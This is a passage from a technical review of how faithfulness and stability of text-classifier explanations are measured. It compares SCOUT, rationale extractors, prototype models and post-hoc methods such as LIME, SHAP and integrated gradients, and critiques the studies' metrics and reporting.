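Edin and colleagues count eleven earlier studies that compared raw scores between models. One is a 2022 study by George Chrysostomou and Nikolaos Aletras of explanations on text from unfamiliar domains, which appeared before normalisation was proposed. SCOUT appeared afterwards but still reports raw scores.

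Some differences between classifiers remain after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, the best attribution method tested, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that attribution methods make simplifying assumptions that suit some classifiers better than others, but they haven't tested this.

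One reasonable objection to correcting for the classifier is that users choose a whole system, and a classifier that relies on four words is easier to explain than one that relies on forty. SCOUT may well have this advantage, and its short rationales are useful. But Edin and colleagues recommend separately measuring how many words a model relies on. Otherwise, a mediocre explanation of a classifier that uses few words could look more faithful than an excellent explanation of a more complicated one.

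### Masking words that a selector chose

Rationale extractors raise another problem, because masking some words can make the selector choose different ones. Suppose a selector picks "a tedious mess" from the film review and the predictor gives "negative" a probability of 0.94. The test then masks those three words.

If the original selection stays fixed, the predictor receives only three mask tokens. Its probability for the negative class might fall to 0.50, for a comprehensiveness of 0.44. If the selector runs again, it might choose "a half-empty cinema", and the predictor might still give the negative class a probability of 0.85. Comprehensiveness would then be only 0.09.

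Keeping the selection fixed tests whether the predictor used the selected words, while rerunning the selector tests whether the whole system needed them. The fixed version also gives good scores to selectors that encode the label in their choice of words. If a selected comma means "negative", masking it removes the predictor's only information. In a review with several commas, rerunning the selector could select another one, and the probability would hardly change.

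Jia and colleagues define their measures using the model's probability for the altered text. This suggests that the selector runs again, but they don't say so. Without that detail, readers can't interpret the scores for RNP, HardKuma and L2X with confidence.

### Ranking words that have the same score

Deletion AUC needs an order for removing words, and a yes-or-no rationale doesn't provide one. Jia and colleagues score each selected word 1 and every other word 0, but they don't say how they order words with the same score.

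The order in which the selected tokens are removed can affect deletion AUC more than the choice of method does. For example, a selector might choose 20 tokens from a text of 100 when the prediction depends on just one of them, and removing that token lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30. The SCOUT evaluation removes 5% of the tokens at a time, so deletion AUC is about 0.32 if the decisive token is in the first batch and about 0.41 if it is in the fourth. The rationale is the same in both cases, but the difference of 0.09 is three times SCOUT's lead over HardKuma.

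Ties also affect comprehensiveness because of the 90% rule. If RNP selects 20 words with equal scores, 18 of them make up 90% of the total. The evaluation therefore removes 18 and leaves two in the text, and the paper has no stated rule for choosing which two. If one of them is "tedious", the prediction may stay the same, which would make a correct rationale look incomplete.

Averaging over many random orders would remove the effect of chance, but yes-or-no rationales would still be at a disadvantage. They don't rank the selected words by importance, so a measure based on ranking penalises them for lacking information they aren't meant to provide. Comparing complete rationales of equal length would be fairer.

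### When post-hoc methods win

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* reports a broader comparison, and its results suggest the opposite. Marc Brinner and Sina Zarrieß tested six post-hoc methods and several rationale models on two datasets. One contains 2,000 film reviews, and the other, INAS, contains the titles and abstracts of 954 papers on invasive species, which a classifier matches to ten hypotheses in the field.

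All the post-hoc methods explained the same standard classifier on each dataset. For film reviews this was a BERT model, and for INAS it was a version of BERT trained on medical research. Each rationale model had its own classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency at 19 cut-offs, from 5% to 95% of the tokens, and averaged the results.

The table includes five of the post-hoc methods and four of the rationale models. MaRC, described earlier, searches for a mask for each text. The two-player model has RNP's design, and the three-player model adds a complement predictor. RTP is Brinner and Zarrieß's new model.

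| Method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | INAS: comprehensiveness | INAS: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Post-hoc methods** | | | | |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.827 | −0.029 | 0.587 | −0.012 |
| LIME | 0.603 | 0.005 | 0.406 | 0.097 |
| Occlusion | 0.569 | −0.021 | 0.352 | 0.078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.484 | 0.049 | 0.538 | 0.030 |
| MaRC | 0.478 | 0.036 | 0.459 | 0.040 |
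| **Rationale models** | | | | |
| Two-player | 0.210 | −0.024 | 0.367 | −0.052 |
| Three-player | 0.354 | 0.003 | 0.472 | 0.017 |
| A2R | 0.320 | 0.109 | 0.338 | 0.128 |
| RTP | 0.851 | −0.029 | 0.697 | 0.088 |

On film reviews, every post-hoc method had better comprehensiveness than every rationale model except RTP. The results on INAS were less clear, because the three-player model beat LIME, occlusion and MaRC on comprehensiveness, and the two-player model had the best sufficiency of any method.

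These results conflict with the SCOUT comparison, in which RNP's comprehensiveness was 0.13 higher than that of integrated gradients. Here, integrated gradients beat a model with RNP's design by 0.27 on film reviews and 0.17 on INAS. The studies used different data, cut-offs and implementations, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Brinner and Zarrieß built their own two-player model from BERT, and Yuan and Yu found that RNP chose worse words with BERT than with a smaller network.

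Training could also lower the comprehensiveness of rationale models, because their predictors learn from incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues found that this kind of training lowers the best attainable comprehensiveness. It would help with sufficiency, on which the two-player model did well.

Brinner and Zarrieß also calculate both measures from the probability of the correct label. On INAS, classification F1 was 0.776 for the standard classifier and 0.654 for A2R. When a classifier gets a text wrong, the correct label often already has a low probability, so removing the rationale can't lower it much. A2R's low comprehensiveness may therefore be partly due to its classification errors.

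Comparisons among the post-hoc methods are safer because these methods all explain the same classifier. On film reviews, Shapley value sampling had a comprehensiveness of 0.827, compared with 0.484 for integrated gradients. A study that used only integrated gradients would have badly underestimated the comprehensiveness that post-hoc attribution could reach on that classifier.

### Why RTP is an unusual rationale model

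The way RTP works makes its results harder to use as evidence for building explanations into the classifier. A single BERT model reads the whole text and produces both a label and a score for each token. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* credits the older two-player design with restricting the classifier to selected words. RTP deliberately drops this restriction, and with it the guarantee that unselected words did not affect the label.

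During training, RTP makes two altered versions of each text. One keeps the high-scoring words and fades out the rest, and the other does the opposite. The model learns to score words so that the first version preserves the correct label and the second makes that label less likely. These training goals closely resemble the sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures, so good results on them partly show that the training worked.

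The scoring is trained on the altered texts, but the classifier learns only from complete texts, so it doesn't learn to rely on signals encoded in a selector's choices. RTP's classification F1 was 0.975 on film reviews and 0.777 on INAS, slightly above the standard classifier's 0.965 and 0.776. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the difference to variation between training runs and don't claim a general improvement.

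RTP resembles a fast post-hoc method trained together with its classifier. On film reviews, it beat Shapley value sampling by 0.024 on comprehensiveness and tied with it on sufficiency. Because the two explain different classifiers, a lead that small doesn't show which explanations are more faithful. RTP's advantage in speed is clearer, since it produces its scores along with the label, while Shapley value sampling runs the classifier many times for each text.

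### Prototypes that explain another model

A prototype model can also serve as a post-hoc explanation of another model. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) presents ProtoSurE, which trains a prototype model to imitate the labels that a large language model gives to texts. The user then takes the prototype model's explanation as an explanation of the language model's prediction. Like earlier prototype models, ProtoSurE multiplies similarities by learned weights, but it does this for each sentence and sums the results.

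Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE against four attribution methods: SHAP, integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity on a text with its activity on a baseline. Four language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters labelled texts from IMDB, hotel reviews, DBPedia and consumer complaints, giving 2,000 labelled texts for each combination of model and dataset.

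*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents a revised version of the study. The table averages the individual results over the four datasets, using the revised figures for the first three language models and the 2025 figures for Mistral-7B, which the revised paper's main table omits.

| Language model | ProtoSurE: comprehensiveness | Integrated gradients: comprehensiveness | ProtoSurE: sufficiency | Integrated gradients: sufficiency |
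|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.189 | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.107 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.185 | 0.144 | 0.154 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.362 | 0.217 | 0.168 | 0.137 |

ProtoSurE has better comprehensiveness with all four language models and better sufficiency with three. Some of the reported averages are unreliable. The 2026 paper reports ProtoSurE's average comprehensiveness as 0.192 in its table and 0.189 in its text, but the 12 individual results average about 0.175, which is still higher than the 0.138 for integrated gradients. For Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia, ProtoSurE's comprehensiveness fell from 0.271 to 0.191 between the papers, leaving it only 0.003 ahead of integrated gradients.

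The revised paper adds a test of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini on hotel reviews. ProtoSurE had a comprehensiveness of 0.005, compared with 0.004 for GPT-4o-mini's own explanations, −0.018 for occlusion and −0.020 for SHAP. Removing the sentences that any of these methods marked as important hardly changed the model's confidence, so ProtoSurE's lead of 0.001 over GPT-4o-mini's own explanations means little.

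### What ProtoSurE's lead measures

ProtoSurE was designed to score sentences, while the other methods score tokens. Wei and colleagues convert token scores into sentence scores by averaging them, which can hide a decisive word in a long sentence. Suppose "tedious" scores 0.40 in a 20-word sentence and the other words score zero. The sentence averages 0.02, so it would rank below a four-word sentence in which every word scores 0.03.

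Methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients produce scores that add up to a change in output, so a sentence's total score is a more natural measure of its importance than its average. Wei and colleagues also tried totals and maximums and say averages gave the most reasonable results, but they don't report the results for totals or maximums.

Wei and colleagues define comprehensiveness using "the model's confidence" but don't specify whether the model is the language model or ProtoSurE. If the language model classified the shortened texts, all the methods were explaining the same classifier, and the comparison was fairer than SCOUT's. If ProtoSurE classified them, the test measured how well ProtoSurE explains its own classifications. The printed formula doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it subtracts the average fall in confidence from 1, which would give a smaller fall a better score.

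ProtoSurE's labels match the language model's 89.6% of the time on average, but only 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on DBPedia. When they differ, ProtoSurE's calculation supports a label the language model didn't predict. Even when the labels match, the two models may reach them in different ways, which is Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another. Wei and colleagues reduce this risk by giving ProtoSurE word scores from a post-hoc method applied to the language model. With Llama-3.1-8B, these scores raised average agreement on three datasets from 91.1% to 91.9%.

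ProtoSurE is a post-hoc explanation that depends on another post-hoc method, so it is weak evidence for choosing built-in explanations over post-hoc ones. Its results suggest that sentences and prototypes can be a useful way to present post-hoc explanations.

### A fairer comparison

A fair test would explain one trained classifier in several ways. For SCOUT, these should include its usual highlight, occlusion, LIME, Shapley value sampling and integrated gradients, with random scores as a reference. Another method could use SCOUT's transport plans for both classes to score each span by how much it contributed to the winning class's lead.

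Every method should select the same number of words, and the comparison should be repeated at several lengths. This avoids the 90% rule and lets researchers compare methods that rank words with methods that only select them. LIME and Shapley value sampling would need enough altered texts to produce reliable scores. Researchers should report comprehensiveness and sufficiency, say whether any selection step runs again after masking, and average over random orders when words are tied.

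Methods that work by deleting words have an advantage on these measures, so the test should also include texts with planted evidence, like those used by Zhou and Shah. If SCOUT's highlight still beat the post-hoc methods, that would be good evidence that it explains SCOUT more faithfully than they do. The same experiment could be run on a trained HardKuma model, comparing its own rationales with the post-hoc explanations.

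Comparing SCOUT's explanations with the best post-hoc explanations of RoBERTa is a separate task that would first require normalising the scores for each classifier. Edin and colleagues report that normalisation took about ten minutes per 512-token text for BERT on an A100 GPU, so a sample of 1,000 such texts would take about a week for one classifier. Some comparisons would take far longer, because AG News needed a search 200 times as wide as the other datasets.

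The raw limits should appear alongside the normalised scores. If a classifier's highest and lowest possible scores are only 0.02 apart, a raw difference of 0.005 between two explanations becomes a quarter of the normalised scale.

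## Which explanations survive small changes to the input?

Jia and colleagues claim that SCOUT's explanations are more stable and more faithful than those of other methods. In this research, an explanation can be stable when the text is edited slightly, when the same method is run again on the same text, or when the classifier is retrained with a different random seed (a number that fixes the random choices made in training). A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, and repeated runs are an issue for only some methods.

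| Approach | Edits to the text | Repeated runs on one text | Retraining with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Can change the scores | Can change the scores | Can change the scores |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Can change the scores | No effect | Can change the scores |
| Rationale extraction | Can change the rationale | No effect, unless the selector still draws words at random | Can change the rationale |
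| Prototypes | Can change the match | No effect | Can change the match and the prototypes |

### Overlap after a few synonyms

The usual way to compare two rationales, A and B, is intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The intersection over union (IoU) of two rationales is the number of words in both divided by the number in at least one. If the rationale for a film review is "a tedious mess" before an edit and "the story is a tedious mess" after it, the two share three of six words, so the IoU is 0.5.

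Jia and colleagues replace a random 10% of each text's content words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They extract a rationale before and after, using the 90% rule both times, and average the IoU over the test set. The table gives their results over seven datasets and two columns calculated from those results. The share of words kept is calculated assuming that both rationales have the same length. The last column is the expected overlap between two random selections from a 200-token text, each as long as the method's average rationale.

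| Method | Average IoU | Share of words kept | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 0.63 | 77% | 0.04 |
| HardKuma | 0.57 | 73% | 0.04 |
| L2X | 0.56 | 72% | 0.05 |
| RNP | 0.55 | 71% | 0.05 |
| ProtoryNet | 0.54 | 70% | 0.06 |
| ProtoLens | 0.53 | 69% | 0.06 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.51 | 68% | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 59% | 0.09 |

SCOUT leads, but it beats HardKuma by less than one word in a rationale of about 15. Even SCOUT's rationales lose nearly a quarter of their words after an edit that may not touch the evidence. The test would replace one or two of the film review's 16 content words. If it replaced two, "tedious" and "mess" would both remain about three times out of four.

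Jia and colleagues take the result as a sign that SCOUT has "a more robust convergence landscape" than methods trained by reinforcement learning or masking. Convergence is about whether training reaches a similar solution each time, but their test edits the input of a model that has already been trained, so it gives no evidence about convergence. They do not report how much rationales from different training seeds overlap.

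### High overlap without an explanation

A method that always highlights the first ten words of a text would score an IoU of about 1 on this test, far above SCOUT's.

Random highlighting also produces some overlap. If a method picks k of n words at random, and does so again after the edit, the two selections share k²/n words on average. Dividing that by the size of their union gives roughly

chance IoU = k / (2n − k)

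Two random selections of 15 words from a 30-word text have an expected IoU of about 0.33, compared with 0.04 for 14 words from a 200-word text. An IoU of 0.40 is barely better than chance on the short text but far above chance on the long one. Averages over datasets with different text lengths hide this difference.

Chance doesn't account for SCOUT's lead. Longer rationales overlap more by chance, but integrated gradients has the longest rationales and the lowest score. Correcting for chance with (IoU − chance) / (1 − chance) gives 1 for identical rationales and 0 for random ones. At 200 tokens per text, the corrected scores are 0.62 for SCOUT and 0.37 for integrated gradients, a slightly larger gap than before the correction.

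The 90% rule is a more likely source of bias. In the invented heat-map for the film review, the rule kept four leading words and eight of 30 background words with equal scores. Suppose an edit shifts the background scores slightly and changes which eight are kept. On average, two of the original eight will be kept again, so the two selections will share six of 18 words, an IoU of 0.33. Applied to the same two heat-maps, a rule that kept only the top two words would select "tedious" and "mess" both times, giving an IoU of 1. Integrated gradients tends to spread its scores across many words, so this probably explains part of its low result.

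Rationale extractors may also score lower because the 90% rule drops two of every 20 selected words when all have equal scores. If the rule picks those two at random each time, a selection of 20 words that doesn't change at all gets an IoU of only about 0.82.

Replacing a word with a synonym can also shift the positions of later tokens, because the synonym may have more word pieces than the original. The rationales in the SCOUT paper are sets of token positions, so they change with the shift. If one extra piece appears early in the review, "a tedious mess" moves from positions 33–35 to 34–36. Without realignment, the IoU between the old and new positions is 0.5, even though the rationale contains the same words. The paper doesn't describe any realignment.

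### Sometimes the explanation should change

WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word. "Mess" can mean an awkward situation, so "pickle" is among its synonyms, and "a tedious mess" may become "a tedious pickle". Preferring synonyms with the same part of speech, as Jia and colleagues do, doesn't prevent this. A classifier that treated "mess" as strong evidence may find none in "pickle" and rely more on "tedious". A faithful explanation would then leave out "pickle", and its IoU would fall.

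Even replacing a word with a good synonym can change which words a classifier relies on. "Ho-hum" means much the same as "tedious", but a classifier may ignore it if the word was rare in its training data. If so, an explanation that still highlighted "ho-hum" after the swap would be more stable but less faithful than one that didn't.

The SCOUT protocol, as described, also doesn't check whether the edit changes the predicted class. A text whose prediction flips counts the same as any other, although its explanation ought to change. As with the faithfulness scores, a low result may come from a classifier that reacts strongly to synonyms rather than from a poor explanation method. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness measures for attribution largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, and they call for a measure that exposes the weaknesses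 of the attribution method rather than those of the network.

### Comparing different texts

Some researchers measure stability by comparing explanations of similar texts instead of editing the input. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, compare each text with 20 neighbours from the same predicted class: the ten that share the most words with it and the ten whose BERT encodings are closest. They take the top ten words from each text's explanation, leave out common function words, and average the intersection over union (IoU) between the text's words and each neighbour's.

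The scores are very low. On IMDB, AIM, the paper's own method, gets 6.1%, L2X gets 4.5% and LIME gets 1.4%. Two lists of ten words with an IoU of 6.1% have about one word in common. L2X's 4.5% can't be compared with its 0.56 in the SCOUT paper, because the two studies address different questions. Two negative reviews can be close neighbours even if one contains "a tedious mess" and the other "dull and muddled", and correct explanations of the two would share no words. A method could also raise its score by favouring words that appear in many reviews, whether or not they affected the predictions.

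Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a similar problem in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. Their score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of texts with the same label. Cosine similarity compares two lists entry by entry, but in text the fifth entry belongs to a different word in each sentence. "A tedious mess" and "The story is a tedious mess" could therefore score close to zero, although the same phrase determines both labels. To test robustness, they paraphrase the texts with WordNet and recalculate the score among the paraphrases. They never compare a text's explanation with that of its own paraphrase, so a drop in the score wouldn't show that any particular explanation had changed.

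### Edits that change the explanation but not the prediction

Researchers can also search for edits that disrupt an explanation instead of making random ones. For methods based on plain gradients, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises earlier proofs that a very small change to the input can change the scores greatly while barely changing the prediction. This happens because many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at creases, where the slope changes abruptly. For example, if the output rises with a slope of 1 until some input quantity reaches 5 and is level after that, the slope is 1 at 4.99 and 0 at 5.01, though the outputs are nearly identical. Both slopes are correct, so the instability comes from the shape of the function and not from an error in calculating the gradient.

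Those proofs concern inputs that can change by tiny amounts, which words cannot. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) replaced words with others of similar meaning, kept only edits that left the predicted class unchanged, and looked for the ones that changed LIME's explanation the most. In one patient's description of symptoms, "a lot of heartburn" became "a lots of heartburn" and "I vomit a lot" became "I puked a lot".

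| Rank | Original explanation | Explanation after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn (1.77) | heartburn (2.16) |
| 2 | eat (0.59) | choking (0.35) |
| 3 | vomit (0.35) | puked (0.34) |
| 4 | choking (0.26) | eat (0.33) |
| 5 | feel (0.17) | like (0.11) |
| 6 | lot (0.15) | pain (0.09) |

The two six-word lists share only three of their nine distinct words, an IoU of 0.33, though most readers would say that little has changed. "Heartburn" still ranks first by a wide margin, and "puked" has replaced "vomit". Counting "vomit" and "puked" as the same word raises the IoU to 0.50. Burger and colleagues applied nine similarity measures to the full explanations and got values from 0.10 to 0.90 for this one pair.

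Whether LIME looks fragile therefore depends on the measure. The next table shows how often the search pushed the similarity below a given threshold on the symptom descriptions, which average 29 words. Each figure comes from 50 examples.

| Similarity measure | Below 40% | Below 50% | Below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall (same word at the same rank) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jaccard (the same as IoU) | 52% | 98% | 100% |
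| Rank-biased overlap, strong emphasis on top words | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, mild emphasis on top words | 0% | 8% | 28% |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0% | 2% | 14% |

With plain IoU, LIME looks fragile half the time at a 40% threshold and nearly always at 50%. With weighted Jaccard, it looks robust at either threshold. Burger and colleagues recommend measures that give credit for synonyms, and they find rank-biased overlap a good compromise. A measure that emphasises the top few words also makes more sense than IoU for someone who reads only those words in a heat-map.

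These are worst cases found by a search, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording has this effect. The texts are also short. Burger and colleagues gave up on testing IMDB reviews because the search would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

### Repeated runs of the same explainer

Burger and colleagues attribute the 100% success rate under the Kendall measure mainly to LIME's random sampling rather than to the edits. LIME's rankings vary so much between runs that any strict measure will show a difference, even if the text stays the same. Testing the effect of edits on LIME therefore requires a control, which means running LIME twice on the unedited text. If those two runs have an IoU of 0.60, an IoU of 0.58 after an edit is no evidence that the edit mattered.

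More computation reduces this noise. A method that estimates Shapley values from random word orders averages each word's effect on the output across those orders. If those effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, using 100 orders gives each score a standard error of 0.02, so words scoring 0.05 and 0.04 will often swap places between runs. With 10,000 orders, the standard error falls to 0.002 and the ranking should hold, but this requires a hundred times as many runs of the classifier.

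Stable attribution scores can still be unfaithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work in which researchers trained a model to make discriminatory predictions on real data, while LIME and Kernel SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations for it. Such explanations could be the same every time.

### Retraining the classifier

Retraining a model seems to change its explanations more than the explainer's random sampling does, at least in one comparison. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) explained predictions about students on four online courses. The study trained a model five times with different seeds and, separately, ran the explainer five times on a single model. The feature scores varied much more across the five models, which performed equally well, than across the explainer runs. On two courses, the explainer's seed made almost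 no difference. Student records aren't text, but *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites a similar 2022 finding that SHAP and integrated gradients are both volatile when the same kind of model is retrained with new seeds.

The most thorough evidence for text comes from Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They trained 200 copies of a language model on each dataset, changing only the seed, which set the order of the training examples, the starting values of the final layer and the units that dropout temporarily switched off. They kept only copies with equivalent accuracy and texts on which all those copies agreed. They scored each word with layer-wise relevance propagation, a deterministic method that passes the output back through the network to the input. They measured stability as the correlation between one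 copy's word scores and the average scores of the others.

In the simplest task, every ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James", and that name determined the label. The explanations agreed almost perfectly across copies. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Accuracy was still perfect, but the correlation between explanations fell to about 0.7 for that class, whose sentences had no word that a correct explanation could highlight.

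A correlation of 0.7 is high when there is nothing for the explanations to find, since random scores would give about 0. The highest average scores seemed to fall at the beginning and end of the sentences and around the replaced word. Part of the agreement may therefore arise because the explanations favor the same positions, as with the method that always highlights the first ten words. Comparing them with a baseline of randomly chosen words would not reveal this.

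On real tasks, explanations were more stable for a model that separated astrophysics from mathematics abstracts than for one that separated news reports from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the news texts were also longer, and the two tasks may have used different languages.

Each copy is a different classifier, so explanations can differ between seeds without any of them being wrong. But a researcher who wants to know which words make reviews negative should average over many seeds.

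Loncour and colleagues tested only post-hoc scores, but rationale extractors have a specific reason to vary between runs. When a selector and predictor interlock, they settle on whichever evidence they started with, so two seeds could produce rationales from different sentences. Prototype numbers are arbitrary in each run, so researchers would have to compare prototype models by the training texts they display.

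### Stable predictions and stable explanations

The evidence that prototype models are robust concerns their predictions rather than their explanations. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, added a prototype layer to three language models and attacked them with five programs that alter characters or words until the prediction becomes wrong. TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, succeeded against BERT without prototypes 99.9% of the time on IMDB and 61.3% on DBPedia. With prototypes, its success rates fell to 79.8% and 41.0%.

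Those results use the settings that held up best under attack. Sourati and colleagues varied the number of prototypes, the distance measure and three training penalties, which allows up to 270 combinations for each language model. On altered texts prepared in advance, the best prototype models outperformed ordinary ones in 93.7% of comparisons. Averaged over all settings, prototype models did better in only 31.2%. Using just two prototypes, or clustering the training texts tightly around them, made the models less robust. Ordinary classifiers trained on altered texts were more robust than the prototype models in 71.2% of comparisons.

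Three examples from DBPedia show that a robust prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. The model classifies each entry, and the explanation consists of the two prototypes that most influenced the classification.

| Entry and edit | Prediction | Top two prototypes before | Top two prototypes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Roman Catholic "Diocese" becomes a "Bishop" | Place, unchanged | 1 and 14 | 1 and 14 |
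| A "professor emerita" becomes a "poet and scholar" | Agent, unchanged | 2 and 8 | 2 and 7 |
| A "saint" becomes a "street" | Agent, then Place (wrong) | 2 and 8 | 1 and 14 |

In the second case, prototype 7 replaced prototype 8, although Sourati and colleagues write that the prototypes stayed the same in the first two cases. Prototype 8 stands for agents, the class that includes people, and prototype 7 stands for works. The prediction is the same, but the IoU of the two explanations is one third. The new match may well be accurate, since poets are associated with works. In the third case the explanation changed along with the prediction, as it should.

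"Stability" can mean that the prediction stays the same, rather than the explanation. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines a stability rate as the share of perturbations, up to a given size, that preserve the prediction. An explanation can have a high stability rate and still change completely when a synonym replaces one word.

### Reporting overlap with the change in output

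An overlap score is easier to interpret next to the change in the classifier's output. The table shows invented results for three edits to the film review. Before the edits, the rationale was "a tedious mess" and the classifier assigned "negative" a 94% probability.

| Edit | Probability of "negative" after the edit | New rationale | IoU by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "winter" to "wintertime" | 94% | "for the wintertime" | 0 |
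| "tedious" to "ho-hum" | 82% | "mess" | 0.33 |
| "mess" to "pickle" | 62% | "a tedious pickle" | 1 |

The first result suggests a faulty explanation, because the output didn't change and the new rationale is irrelevant. The second may be a faithful response to a word the classifier doesn't recognise. The third has perfect overlap and would rank best on that measure alone, but it is suspect because the probability fell by 32 points and the rationale still includes the word that seems to have lost its influence.

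Studies should also report how much overlap to expect without any real explanation. At a minimum, they should give the overlap from the formula for random words. A second baseline could choose words by position alone. For methods that involve chance, studies should also report the overlap between two runs on the unedited text. All rationales should be the same length, for the same reason as in tests of faithfulness.

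An unchanged output doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the same words as before. If a review contains two insults and an edit weakens one, the other may keep the probability at 94%. To check, one can measure the comprehensiveness of both the old and the new rationale on the edited text. In the "wintertime" example, masking "a tedious mess" might lower the probability by 0.54 and masking "for the wintertime" by 0.02, in which case the explanation shouldn't have changed. If the new rationale has the larger effect, the change was justified. If the effects are equal, the text probably contains two sufficient pieces of evidence, and the method has switched from one to the other. This check shares the weakness of other tests that mask words, but it takes only three runs of the classifier per edited text.
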